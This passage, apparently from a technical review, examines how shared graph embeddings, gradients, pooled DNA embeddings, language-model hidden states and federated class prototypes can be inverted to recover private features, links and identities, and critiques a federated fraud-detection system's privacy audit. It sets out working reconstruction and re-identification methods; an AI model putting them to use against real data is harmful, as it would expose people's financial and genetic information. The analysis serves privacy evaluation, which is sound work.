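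Other omissions suggest that an adversary could recover more than the audit reported. A decoder of this size has about 87,000 parameters if it outputs all 166 features, while the one that Hoefler and colleagues used on photographs had about two million. Commey and colleagues don't report trying a larger decoder or a search that uses the encoder's weights. A partner would also receive a new embedding of each boundary node in every round, so by the end it could have 50 embeddings of the same features from slightly different encoders. The later encoders may differ too little for all 50 to be useful, but an adversary could train a decoder on several at once.

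The score of 0.32 is thus neither a maximum for what a partner could recover nor, without a clean split, a dependable minimum.

### The comparison with gradient sharing

Commey and colleagues also claim that the embeddings provide "stronger privacy than gradient-based approaches". They cite earlier work in which attackers reconstructed training data from gradients, and argue that the non-linear steps in an embedding make inversion much harder. But they ran no gradient attack on their own system, so the R-squared of 0.32 can't be compared with a gradient-based result from the same system.

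In FedGraph-VASP, each firm sends its embeddings as well as its new weights. The server can subtract the weights it sent out from the new ones to get the combined effect of the firm's gradient steps in that round. The embeddings disclose additional information, so sharing them can't make the firms safer than federated averaging alone.

Suitable attacks existed when the paper appeared. *GRAIN* (2025) recovers the connections and node features of a graph from gradients, with up to 75 per cent exact reconstruction on chemical graphs. *Who Owns This Sample* (2025) reconstructs node features from the gradients of a network's first layer and then works out which client they came from. Neither result transfers directly to this system. GRAIN depends on features that take a limited set of values, as in molecules, whereas payment amounts are continuous. An update after three passes over a large graph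 would probably also be harder to invert than a single gradient. The claim that embeddings are safer could therefore be true for a particular attacker, but nobody has tested it on this system.

### Why the membership result was so different

Commey and colleagues also ran a membership inference attack with shadow models, which are imitations of the target model that the attacker trains on records it chooses. The attacker observes how the shadow models' outputs differ between records that were in their training data and records that weren't, then looks for the same difference in the target's outputs. The attack reached an AUC of 0.95. AUC is the probability that the attacker gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

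The two results are compatible because a membership attacker already has the features that an inversion attacker is trying to recover, and only wants to know whether the model trained on them. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) define a version of the problem in which the attacker receives the whole graph, including every node's features and label. The AUC of 0.95 therefore measures how well the attacker distinguishes training members from non-members, not how much data was reconstructed, and membership can be exposed even when inversion reaches an R-squared of only 0.32.

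Commey and colleagues accept the membership leakage for three reasons. They consider it normal for graph networks without formal privacy protection, particularly on sparse graphs. They regard amounts, timing and behaviour as the information most worth protecting. They also argue that cooperating firms often already know one another's customers because of the Travel Rule, an international standard under which firms exchange the sender's and recipient's names for transfers above 1,000 dollars.

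The third reason covers only part of the leakage. Under the Travel Rule, only the two firms on either side of a transfer learn about it, and the rule reveals nothing about customers who never send money to another firm. FedGraph-VASP assumes a private set intersection so that partners learn only which accounts they share. A successful membership attack could undo this protection, because Bitcoin transactions are public and a partner could in principle test them one by one to find out which ones another firm had in its records.

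An AUC of 0.95 is not enough to judge how serious this is, because attacks with the same AUC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. Lassila and colleagues stress results at those rates because an attacker with few false positives can act on its findings.

The choice of non-members also matters. Khosla (2026), in *Impact of Graph Structure on Membership-Inference Risk for Graph Neural Networks*, shows that the way researchers select the training part of a graph can itself reveal which nodes are members, because training and test nodes then have systematically different neighbourhoods. The usual Elliptic split puts the first 34 time steps in the training data and the last 15 in the test data. If the audit drew its members and non-members from these two periods, the attacker may have learned partly to tell early transactions from late ones.

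The attack also targets the trained model rather than the embeddings, so federated averaging without any exchange might leak just as much. Commey and colleagues report no membership test on federated averaging alone, so it is unclear whether the exchange contributed to the 0.95.

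## Why can averaging over neighbours in a graph be undone?

Commey and colleagues rely on averaging over neighbours and the network's non-linear functions to give their embeddings "computational privacy". The term implies that an adversary would need an impractical amount of computing to recover the features. Averaging alone doesn't provide this protection, because each average is a linear equation in the original values, and computers solve large systems of linear equations quickly. Recovery then depends on whether the adversary has enough equations and knows which accounts went into each one.

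### What makes a function one-way

A one-way function, as noted earlier, is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Cryptographers make this precise for a function *f* by drawing *x* at random from all strings of *n* bits. For every algorithm *A* whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, and for every constant *c*,

Pr[*f*(*A*(*f*(*x*))) = *f*(*x*)] < 1/*n*ᶜ

must hold once *n* is large enough. The algorithm succeeds if it finds any matching input, even one that differs from the original *x*. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate. A computer multiplies them almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a sufficiently large product.

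Being hard to invert is different from losing information. A function that returns zero for every input loses all information about the input, yet it isn't one-way, because any input produces the same output. Multiplying two primes keeps all the information about them, because the product determines both, but recovering them from the product is hard.

An output can also look scrambled and still be easy to invert. Suppose a retailer multiplies a customer's thirty purchase values by a thirty-by-thirty table of random weights. Nobody could recognise the result, but anyone with the weights can recover the purchases by solving thirty equations.

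Averaging over neighbours may lose information, depending on the graph, but nobody designed it to be hard to invert. The embeddings look scrambled mainly because the network also mixes the features with learned weights, and in federated averaging every participant has those weights.

Even a one-way function might not protect a customer record. The definition assumes random inputs from a very large set, but a payment in whole euros up to 10,000 has only 10,000 possible values, so an adversary can try them all. A one-way function may also reveal part of its input. For example, if *g* is one-way, so is the function that takes *x* and *y* and returns *x* together with *g*(*y*).

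### Three accounts in a row

Suppose account A deals with B, and B deals with C. Their average payments are 10, 40 and 70 euros. A graph network replaces each value with the average of the account's own value and its neighbours' values.

| Account | True value | Values in the average | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10, 40 | 25 |
| B | 40 | 10, 40, 70 | 40 |
| C | 70 | 40, 70 | 55 |

An adversary who sees the three averages and knows who deals with whom can turn them back into sums. B's sum covers all three accounts and C's covers only B and C, so the difference between them is A's value. The same reasoning gives C's value:

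3 × 40 − 2 × 55 = 10
3 × 40 − 2 × 25 = 70.

Subtracting A's value from A's sum leaves 50 − 10 = 40 for B. The averages lie closer together than the true values, but they contain the same information.

For a larger graph, let *x* be the list of true values, *y* the list of averages and *M* the table of averaging weights, so that *y* = *Mx*. The adversary can compute *x* = *M*⁻¹*y* if *M* has full rank (no row is a weighted sum of the others). Solving the system directly takes a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of accounts, which a laptop can handle for several thousand accounts.

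An adversary who knows some of the values needs fewer averages. If A and C are its own customers and B is the victim's, B's average is enough to recover B's value, because 3 × 40 − 10 − 70 = 40. Institutions that exchange embeddings of boundary accounts are partly in this position, since those accounts deal with the recipient's customers. If B also deals with other customers of the victim, the subtraction gives only the sum of B's value and theirs.

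### When different values give the same averages

Now suppose there are only two accounts, which deal with each other and have values of 10 and 70 euros. Both averages are 40. Any other pair that adds up to 80, such as 30 and 50, would give the same averages, so only the mean can be recovered, not the individual values. The table of weights is singular (it has no inverse) because its two rows are identical.

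This happens whenever two accounts deal with each other and have all their other neighbours in common. In a group of accounts that all deal with each other and with no one else, all the averages are the same.

Small changes to the averaging rule can reverse these results. If the network leaves an account's own value out of the average, the two linked accounts swap values. The first gets 70 and the second gets 10, so the adversary can recover both. For the three accounts in a row, the same change gives 40, 40 and 40. The adversary can then recover B's value but only the mean of A's and C's.

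Singular averaging can also expose some features completely. Suppose the feature is whether a customer has ever missed a repayment, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If two linked customers have an average of 1, both have missed a repayment, and if the average is 0, neither has. Only an average of 0.5 leaves any uncertainty, because it shows that exactly one of them has missed a repayment but not which one.

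### How much one average reveals about each member

If the adversary has only a group's mean, how well it can estimate each member depends on how similar the members are. Let *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ be the values of one feature for *n* accounts. Each has mean 0 and variance 1 across the population, and every pair has the same correlation *r*. The adversary sees *m* = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)/*n*.

The covariance of *x*₁ with *m* contains the variance of *x*₁ once and its covariance with the others *n* − 1 times:

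Cov(*x*₁, *m*) = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The variance of *m* adds up *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances and divides by *n*²:

Var(*m*) = (*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*² = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The two are equal, so the best straight-line estimate of *x*₁ has a slope of 1 and is simply *m*. Its R-squared is the squared covariance divided by the product of the two variances, which leaves

R² = (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

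| Accounts in the average | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If the *n* accounts are unrelated, R-squared is 1/*n*, so averaging over a large group hides each member well. But when accounts are similar, with correlation *r*, R-squared never falls below *r*, however many the network averages. Similar neighbours are common in real graphs, a tendency called homophily. The mean of ten accounts would allow an R-squared of 0.32, the score in Commey and colleagues' audit, at a correlation of only about 0.24.

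These scores cover many such groups and are measured against the population average. This is why two unrelated accounts still give 0.50 even though the adversary can't tell them apart. When their mean is high, both values tend to be higher than usual. No decoder can do better with the mean alone if the features are Gaussian, but for other features, such as the missed repayments, a nonlinear decoder may do better than a linear one.

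Much of the recovery from a large group would happen even without the target's record. With 100 accounts and a correlation of 0.6, the mean gives an R-squared of 0.604 for each account, and the mean of the other 99 would give 0.596. The recipient can still learn a lot about the customer, but nearly all of it comes from the customer's neighbours.

### Reversing the averaging across a whole graph

*Deconvolutional Networks on Graph Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) derives an inverse for a graph convolutional network (GCN), a widely used type of graph network. A GCN sums the neighbours' values with weights that depend on how many neighbours each node has, so its output is close to an average.

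The derivation treats the values on a graph as a mixture of patterns, much as a chord is a mixture of tones. Each pattern has a number *λ* between 0 and 2. It is near 0 if neighbouring nodes have similar values and near 2 if the values alternate between positive and negative from one neighbour to the next. These numbers are the eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes which nodes share an edge. One round of averaging multiplies each pattern by 1 − *λ*, and the inverse filter divides by the same factor:

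*x* = *U* diag(1/(1 − *λ*ᵢ)) *U*ᵀ *σ*⁻¹(*h*).

Here *h* is the smoothed output and *σ*⁻¹ undoes the activation, the non-linear function at the end of the layer. *U*ᵀ splits the result into patterns, and *U* recombines the rescaled patterns.

Exact recovery with this formula requires three things. The adversary must know the graph, because *U* and the eigenvalues come from it. The activation must be invertible. The averaging matrix must have no zero eigenvalue, because averaging permanently erases any pattern with *λ* = 1. If the layer has learned weights, the adversary must also be able to reverse them.

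Noise makes the inversion less accurate. A pattern with *λ* = 0.9 shrinks to a tenth of its size, so the inverse filter multiplies it by ten, along with any noise. If every node's output has independent noise of variance *s*², Li and colleagues show that the reconstruction has a total noise variance of at least about

*s*² Σᵢ 1/(1 − *λ*ᵢ)².

This is never less than the total noise in the outputs, and it can be far greater if some *λ* is close to 1.

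The reconstruction can still be useful even when it amplifies noise. Suppose each of the averages 25, 40 and 55 contains an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 euro. The errors in the reconstructed values then have standard deviations of about 3.6 euros for A and C and 4.1 euros for B. The true values differ by tens of euros, so R-squared would still be about 0.98.

Li and colleagues tried to reconstruct road occupancy, or how much of a stretch of road vehicles fill, at 4,438 sensor stations on California freeways at one moment in June 2020. They compared three decoders by root mean squared error.

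| Decoder | Error |
|---|---|
| Truncated inverse filter | 0.11 |
| GCN used as a decoder | 0.09 |
| Truncated inverse filter with noise removal | 0.07 |

The inverse filter kept much of the variation between neighbouring stations but mixed it with noise, and it lost much of the slowly varying part of the signal. Adding a trained noise-removal step gave the best result, with about 40 per cent less squared error than the GCN decoder.

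The error of 0.11 is for an approximate inverse, not the exact one. To avoid computing the eigenvalues of a large graph, Li and colleagues replaced 1/(1 − *λ*) with 1 + *λ* + *λ*² + *λ*³. This is a good approximation for small *λ*, but at *λ* = 0.9 it gives 3.4 instead of 10, and above *λ* = 1 it has the wrong sign. They don't report the error from always guessing the average occupancy, so their figures can't be converted into R-squared.

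Their decoder is meant for autoencoders, in which an encoder and a decoder are trained together to rebuild the input. A fraud-detection encoder isn't trained for reconstruction. The experiment is therefore evidence that a trained decoder can rebuild inputs despite smoothing and amplified noise, but it doesn't show how much an adversary would recover from another institution's embeddings.

### The rank conditions, and a test with and without the graph

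Sinha, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Inversion Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, proved related conditions for an honest-but-curious server that sees gradients instead of embeddings. Their argument starts with the first layer, where the gradient for a row of weights equals the node's averaged features multiplied by the gradient for the matching bias, a constant that the layer adds. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the averaged features exactly, as long as the bias gradient isn't zero.

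If the server can do this for every node, it has the whole table of averages, *X*ₐ = *ÃX*, where *Ã* contains the averaging weights and *X* the raw features. Two results follow:

- If the server knows the graph and *Ã* has full column rank, it can solve for the features.
- If it knows the features and *X* has full row rank, it can solve for the graph. Full row rank means that no node's list of features is a weighted sum of the others. This requires at least as many features as nodes, so 166 features could identify the edges among at most 166 nodes at a time.

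Dividing the gradients is the only step specific to gradient inversion. The algebra that follows works for anyone who obtains the averages, including someone who receives embeddings and manages to undo the activation and the weights.

In the experiments, the attack searched for inputs that reproduced the gradients of a two-layer neural network with random weights. The data came from graphs of Facebook pages and of GitHub developers. The table gives the size of the error relative to that of the true features, so guessing zero for every feature would score 1.

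| What the server has | GraphSAGE, Facebook | GraphSAGE, GitHub | GCN, Facebook | GCN, GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients for every node, and the graph | 0.00007 | 0.00009 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Gradients for every node | 0.002 | 0.001 | 1.39 | 0.58 |
| Gradients for the target node only | 0.0026 | 0.0028 | 0.81 | 1.27 |

On the Facebook data, the reconstruction for the GCN was close with the graph, but without it was on average worse than guessing zero. The graph made little difference for GraphSAGE. In these tests, Sinha and colleagues used gradients from individual nodes and a sigmoid activation, which is invertible. With batches of 50 nodes, the error for GraphSAGE on the GitHub data rose to 1.32.

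### Why GraphSAGE exposes a node's own features

A GraphSAGE layer computes

*h* = *σ*(*W*₁*a* + *W*₂*x* + *b*),

where *x* holds the node's own features, *a* holds the average over its neighbours and *b* is the bias. The node's features have their own weights, *W*₂, and enter the layer without any averaging. Sinha and colleagues proved that the gradient for *W*₂ reveals them in the same way as the gradient for *W*₁ reveals the average. Once the server has both for every node, it can work out the graph as well, under the same rank condition on the features.

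The separate path also helps an adversary who sees only embeddings. Suppose an account's average payment is 200 euros and its neighbours' average is 500. One output adds the two, giving 700, and another counts the neighbours' average twice, giving 1,200. Subtracting the first output from the second gives the neighbours' average, 500, and subtracting that from 700 gives the account's, 200. The adversary needs to know the weights but not the graph.

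With thirty features, the two paths give sixty unknowns, which 128 outputs could be enough to determine. In Commey and colleagues' system, 166 features give 332 unknowns for 128 outputs, so linear algebra alone could not separate them. A decoder would have to rely on the many correlations between features in that dataset.

### What makes the inversion harder

The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation that replaces negative values with zero, is not invertible. An adversary who sees a zero can't tell whether the original value was −5 or −50. Li and colleagues exclude such functions from their analysis because exact recovery may be impossible even without noise. They assume functions such as the sigmoid, the hyperbolic tangent or the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative values instead of setting them to zero.

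ReLU protects only partially, because each positive output still gives an exact equation, as in the one-layer encoder described earlier. A zero output also shows that the weighted sum was not positive.

A narrow layer that reduces thirty features to ten numbers gives at most ten linear equations for each node, so many different records fit the same output. How much this protects the features depends on the data. If the thirty features vary in only ten independent directions, ten numbers may be enough to recover them all.

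Low rank can even help an attack. *GRAIN*, the gradient attack that reconstructs whole graphs, depends on a layer's gradient having less than full rank. The gradient then spans only some of the possible directions, so the attack can discard any candidate feature list outside that span. It builds small neighbourhoods from the remaining candidates and joins them into a graph.

The GCN errors suggest that not knowing the graph may be the strongest obstacle. In the example with three accounts, the adversary can't recover the exact values from the averages 25, 40 and 55 without knowing which values went into each. But it may be able to detect a wrong guess. If it overlooks the link between B and C, A's average implies that A and B add up to 50, while B's average implies 80. The adversary can then reject that graph and try another.

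### Does the graph stay hidden?

A participant in a payment network already knows part of the graph, because it sees every payment between its own customers and the victim's. It does not see the links among the victim's customers, but the embeddings can reveal many of them.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On provable privacy vulnerabilities of graph representations*, studied a very simple attack in which the adversary infers a link between two nodes if the cosine similarity of their embeddings (how closely they point in the same direction) exceeds a threshold. The adversary doesn't need the features, the model or any auxiliary data. They consider the attack realistic in vertical federated learning when one party holds a confidential graph and sends embeddings to the other.

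The three accounts show why this works. A and B deal with each other, and their averages both include the values 10 and 40, while the averages of A and C, which don't deal with each other, share only one value. With many features, these shared values make linked accounts' embeddings noticeably more alike, even if the accounts themselves have nothing in common.

Wu and colleagues proved this for random graphs whose features are unrelated to their links. If each node has few neighbours, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of nodes, some threshold finds every link. The share of unlinked pairs that it wrongly flags shrinks towards zero as the graph grows. The proof covers networks without activations, and it requires many features and weights that don't distort those features too much.

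They then tested the attack on eight real graphs. The table gives the AUC in per cent, which here is the probability that a linked pair looks more similar than an unlinked one. The first column of results uses the raw features, and the others use embeddings from a two-layer GCN.

| Graph | Raw features | Untrained GCN | Trained GCN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel | 46.2 | 87.3 | 79.4 |
| Chameleon | 55.2 | 87.9 | 82.3 |
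| Actor | 44.7 | 87.1 | 78.5 |
| Cora | 80.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| Citeseer | 87.4 | 99.9 | 99.0 |
| Pubmed | 87.6 | 99.7 | 89.2 |
| Amazon products | 52.0 | 99.6 | 94.5 |
| Reddit | 95.9 | 97.3 | 95.1 |

On the Amazon graph, the raw features were almost useless for finding links, but the embeddings separated linked from unlinked pairs very well, so the averaging itself created the leak. On Reddit, the trained embeddings did no better than the raw features. Training lowered the scores on all eight graphs, and Wu and colleagues suspect this is because trained weights distort the embeddings more.

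An adversary with a high AUC can still have an inaccurate list of links. Cora, a network of scientific papers and their citations, has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 links, but about 3.7 million pairs of nodes. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the unlinked pairs would produce over 36,000 false links. The scores are more worrying when an adversary wants to check a suspected link between two particular nodes than when it wants to reconstruct the whole graph.

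Averaging is harder to undo on dense graphs. Wu and colleagues generated graphs with three groups, linking 30 per cent of pairs within a group and 5 per cent of pairs across groups. The attack fell well short of a full reconstruction and did no better on larger graphs. They also proved that the attack's error can't vanish on such graphs when there are many features, because the embeddings then mainly show which group a node belongs to. Payment graphs can be very sparse, however. The Elliptic transactions have only 2.3 links each on average.

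More layers don't reliably hide the links either. In theory, deeper networks make all embeddings more alike and the attack less accurate. But on the real graphs, going from two layers to five lowered the attack's AUC against the trained GCN only from 97.8 to 97.4 on Cora, and raised it from 94.5 to 98.4 on the Amazon graph.

Other kinds of embedding also reveal structure, though not always individual links. *DeepWalking Backwards* (2021) inverted NetMF embeddings, which encode a node's position in the graph and use no features. The reconstructed graphs had communities similar to those of the originals but lost much of the local detail. Zhou and colleagues' survey of model inversion also describes attacks that have inferred a graph's size, its density and whether it contains a particular smaller graph from a single embedding of the whole graph.

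*Spectral Embeddings Leak Graph Topology* (Nguyen-Cong, Hy and Dinh, April 2026) examines systems that share eigenvectors of the Laplacian as a summary of each local neighbourhood. These eigenvectors are the patterns *U* in the inverse filter, so they come directly from the graph rather than from a trained encoder. The attack reconstructs the links in each neighbourhood, then joins the neighbourhoods using the nodes they share.

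The attack reached an F1 of 74.3 out of 100 on Cora and 66.4 on a citation network of 169,343 papers. In both cases the adversary had up to 32 noisy eigenvectors per neighbourhood and saw the neighbourhoods of 60 per cent of the nodes. Doubling the noise on Cora lowered the score to 69.1.

These scores should be compared with a baseline that uses no eigenvectors, because the neighbourhoods extended only one step from a central node. Every other member of such a neighbourhood is linked to the centre by definition, and the attack has to know the members to match overlaps. An adversary who also knew the centres could list those links without the eigenvectors. With 60 per cent of the nodes chosen at random as centres, the adversary would find about 84 per cent of all links and make no errors, for an F1 of about 91. The score for two-step neighbourhoods on Cora, 78.0, is better evidence of what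 the eigenvectors reveal, because membership no longer shows which nodes are directly linked. Nguyen-Cong and colleagues say that their general argument for recovering a graph from enough eigenvectors is partly heuristic, although they prove a narrower result for single neighbourhoods.

Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) developed a more elaborate attack two months later in *Beyond Homophily*. It adjusts a candidate graph until its embeddings match the observed ones layer by layer. Across nine datasets it improved on earlier attacks, with the largest relative gains on graphs whose linked nodes tend to differ. They found that leakage depends on the combination of graph and architecture, so testing one encoder doesn't show how much another leaks. Simply averaging the evidence from features, embeddings and predictions often added little and sometimes made the result worse.

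*Rethinking Generative Reconstruction Attacks against Graph Neural Network Models* (2026) objects that such attacks assume access to the target's embeddings, which an adversary may not have in practice. This objection is reasonable for a model that returns only predictions, but it doesn't apply to federated systems in which participants send one another embeddings as part of the protocol.

Recovering most of the graph may not be enough to recover the features exactly. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment on the Facebook data, a server with only the GCN's gradients reconstructed the links with an AUC of 0.97, but its error on the features was 1.39, compared with 0.07 when it had the true graph. Mistakes in the reconstructed graph may not be the only cause of the larger error, because the server also had to search for features and links at the same time.

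A trained decoder avoids this difficulty by learning from the adversary's own records how features usually relate to embeddings, so it doesn't have to solve the equations or know the victim's graph. Its estimates will generally be less accurate than an exact inversion, especially for customers whose neighbours are unlike those in the adversary's data.

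## Does averaging over tokens, classes or clients hide the inputs?

Averaging also occurs outside graph networks. Many systems turn a text or a stretch of DNA into one embedding by averaging the vectors for its parts. Some federated systems share one average embedding per class of records, and in others the server sees only the sum of its clients' updates. How much an average hides depends largely on whose data it combines. An average over one patient's DNA, for instance, includes no one else's data to obscure the patient's.

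### Pooling the tokens of one sequence

A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, splits its input into short pieces called tokens and computes a vector, the hidden state, for each one. Mean pooling averages these vectors into a single embedding of fixed size. For *n* tokens with hidden states *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, the embedding is

*e* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ *h*ⱼ.

If each hidden state depended only on its own token, the average would lose the order of the tokens. DNA sequences are made up of four types of nucleotide, A, C, G and T. Three As, two Cs, two Gs and three Ts can form 25,200 different sequences, and all of them would have the same average.

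But a hidden state also depends on the token's position and the tokens around it. For example, suppose A has the value 1 and C has the value 2, and we multiply each value by its position. The sequence AC gives 1 and 4, which average 2.5, while CA gives 2 and 2, which average 2, so the average distinguishes the two orders. With one number per sequence, many longer sequences would still share an average, but real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers.

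Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, measured how much of a DNA sequence an adversary can recover from the mean-pooled embeddings of three networks trained on genomes. DNABERT-2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2 (NTv2) usually combine several nucleotides into a token, and their embeddings have 768 and 1,024 numbers respectively. Evo 2 uses one token per nucleotide, and its embeddings have 4,096 numbers.

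They trained one decoder per network on sequences from the public human reference genome, using roughly one to four million sequences for each of 14 lengths. They tested it on 50,000 sequences per length from elsewhere in the genome. The table gives the average edit similarity and, in brackets, the share of sequences that the decoder recovered without error. Random nucleotides, drawn with their usual frequencies, score between 0.34 and 0.44 depending on the length.

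| Nucleotides | DNABERT-2 | Evo 2 | NTv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.56 (5.5%) | 0.67 (0.6%) | 0.98 (88%) |
| 15 | 0.54 (1.5%) | 1.00 (99.9%) | 0.98 (83%) |
| 25 | 0.53 (0.2%) | 1.00 (96%) | 0.98 (71%) |
| 50 | 0.52 (0.1%) | 0.93 (32%) | 0.88 (18%) |
| 100 | 0.51 (0.0%) | 0.67 (1.6%) | 0.68 (4.2%) |

Memorisation can't explain the high scores. At 15 nucleotides, the training data covered less than 0.1 per cent of all possible sequences, and no test sequence was among them. Scores fall for longer sequences, which have to fit more nucleotides into an embedding of the same size. Kreuer and colleagues suspect that Evo 2's low score at 10 nucleotides comes from how the network processes the ends of very short sequences, but they haven't confirmed this. The decoders for Evo 2 and NTv2 were still improving when training ended, so an adversary with more computing time could probably recover more.

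How well DNABERT-2 resists inversion depends partly on which layer the hidden states come from. In a smaller experiment with 25 nucleotides, the decoder scored 0.50 on the last layer, which the main test used, and 0.72 on the third layer.

High similarity alone doesn't show that an embedding reveals anything personal, because people share most of their DNA. Kreuer and colleagues took 15,000 sequences of 25 nucleotides from real people and found that 14,647 were identical to the reference genome. An adversary who knew each sequence's position in the genome could look it up in the reference and get 98 per cent of them exactly right without an embedding.

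The better test uses the 338 sequences that contained a personal variant and were not in the decoder's training data. The decoder recovered 96 per cent of them exactly from Evo 2 embeddings, 73 per cent from NTv2 embeddings and none from DNABERT-2 embeddings.

### Identifying people from partial reconstructions

Kreuer and colleagues then tried to identify whose DNA a set of embeddings came from. Their adversary has the DNA sequences of 1,000 people from the public 1000 Genomes Project and receives embeddings from one of them. Each site in the genome gives two embeddings, one for each copy of the chromosome. The adversary reconstructs both sequences, compares them with those of every candidate, adds up the similarities over all sites and picks the candidate with the highest total.

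The table shows how many sites the adversary needed to pick the right person 99 per cent of the time. "Variable" sites contain a variant with a population frequency of at least 5 per cent. When the adversary did not know the positions, it searched the reference genome for each reconstruction.

| Network | Variable sites, positions known | Random sites, positions known | Variable sites, positions unknown | Random sites, positions unknown |
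|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 32 | 512 | 64 | 2,048 |
| NTv2 | 32 | 512 | 128 | 2,048 |
| DNABERT-2 | 256 | 4,096 | not reached | not reached |

Identifying one person among 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information. Knowing whether a person has zero, one or two copies of a variant gives 1.5 bits if half of all chromosomes carry it, and less otherwise. So even with perfect reconstructions, the adversary would need about seven highly informative sites. The 32 sites for Evo 2 and NTv2 are not far above this.

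The DNABERT-2 result shows that average similarity can be misleading. At this length, its reconstructions had an average similarity of only 0.53, and hardly any were exact. But if each site matches the right person even slightly better than it matches others, that advantage grows in proportion to the number of sites, while random errors grow only with the square root of that number. With 256 sites, the advantage was large enough to identify almost everyone.

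The attack assumes that the target is among the 1,000 candidates and that the adversary already has every candidate's DNA, knows which embeddings belong to the same person and knows the direction in which the sequences run. Kreuer and colleagues also chose variable sites with common variants, and a hospital's data might be less informative. Identifying one person among a million would require about 20 bits instead of 10, so the attack might need only twice as many sites, but they did not test larger panels.

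The adversary already has the target's DNA, so it gains little from the reconstructed sequences. The harm is that the adversary learns whose embeddings these are, and therefore who any attached diagnosis or other information describes.

### What the injectivity proof covers

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that, with probability one, a common type of language model is injective, meaning that different texts always give different hidden states at the last token.

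The proof considers two texts and the squared distance *D*(*θ*) between their last hidden states, where *θ* stands for the model's parameters.

1. The network consists of very smooth (analytic) functions, so *D* is analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that its volume is zero.
2. For any two texts, some choice of parameters gives them different hidden states. *D* is therefore not zero everywhere.
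3. Training starts from random parameters, which have zero probability of falling in a set without volume.
4. With the usual step sizes, training can't move parameters from a region with volume into such a set, except with probability zero.

Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last hidden states of 100,000 texts, about five billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested.

Their recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the model's weights and the hidden state at every position, not just the last. In these models, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the ones before it. SIPIT can therefore try tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first hidden state, keep that token, and move on to the second position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token text takes at most a million attempts, whereas trying every possible text of that length would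 take up to about 10⁹⁴. On the language model GPT-2, SIPIT recovered all 100 test texts of 20 tokens exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds per text.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports recovering 97.5 per cent of 10-token texts from the same model with a slower method. The adversary can also tell which texts it got wrong, because after a wrong token the hidden states it computes no longer match the real ones. The total mismatch is then about ten billion times that of a correct text.

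Mean pooling prevents this step-by-step recovery because it leaves one vector instead of one per token. The injectivity proof doesn't apply to averages, so it doesn't establish that a pooled embedding determines the text. The proof does cover the last hidden state, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering text from it to future work. An injective function may be hard to invert. For example, it can be hard to recover two primes from their product.

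Rounding can also make different texts indistinguishable. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions between last hidden states in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full or 8-bit precision, but a modest number at 4-bit precision. The hardest pairs to tell apart also moved closer together as the texts grew longer.

The DNA experiment is therefore the better evidence on pooled embeddings. In it, Kreuer and colleagues also found no identical embeddings among samples of 2,000 sequences at each length.

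### Averages of a class

In some federated systems, each client shares prototypes, where a prototype is the average embedding of the client's records in one class. A bank might share one prototype for fraudulent payments and another for legitimate ones. A prototype usually combines several people's records, unlike a pooled DNA embedding.

Wu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Model Aggregation for Federated Learning with Domain Skew*, tried to invert prototypes in a system for classifying images. Each client sends its prototypes to a server, which averages them within groups of similar clients and returns the group averages. Each client then mixes the embeddings of its own images with a group average of the same class and sends the results to the server. For an image embedding *r* and a group average *s*, the mixed embedding is

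*g* = (1 − *α*)*r* + *αs*,

where *α* is a random number, drawn from between 0.2 and 0.5 on one dataset and between 0.3 and 0.7 on the other.

The attack used the encoder's weights to search for a small picture whose embedding matched the one it had. PSNR is in decibels.

| Attacked embedding | Office-Caltech-10, PSNR | Office-Caltech-10, SSIM | PACS, PSNR | PACS, SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single image | 8.43 | 0.207 | 9.13 | 0.235 |
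| One client's class average | 9.52 | 0.209 | 9.00 | 0.229 |
| Group's class average | 9.19 | 0.197 | 10.07 | 0.249 |
| Mixed | 6.92 | 0.169 | 7.58 | 0.217 |

All of these reconstructions are poor. Even at 10 decibels, the typical error is almost a third of the full brightness range. Mixed embeddings gave the lowest scores, but class averages scored about as high as single images and sometimes higher.

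The experiment therefore provides little evidence on whether averaging protects the images. The attack failed even on single-image embeddings, so there was almost no recovery for averaging to reduce. A trained decoder might have recovered more from the single images and revealed a difference, as it did in Hoefler and colleagues' experiments. The scores for averages are also harder to interpret, because an average over many images has no single original to compare with.

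Wu and colleagues also describe a weakness that doesn't depend on the quality of the inversion. A client that receives the average *s* of *m* clients' prototypes knows its own prototype *p* and can remove it:

(*ms* − *p*)/(*m* − 1).

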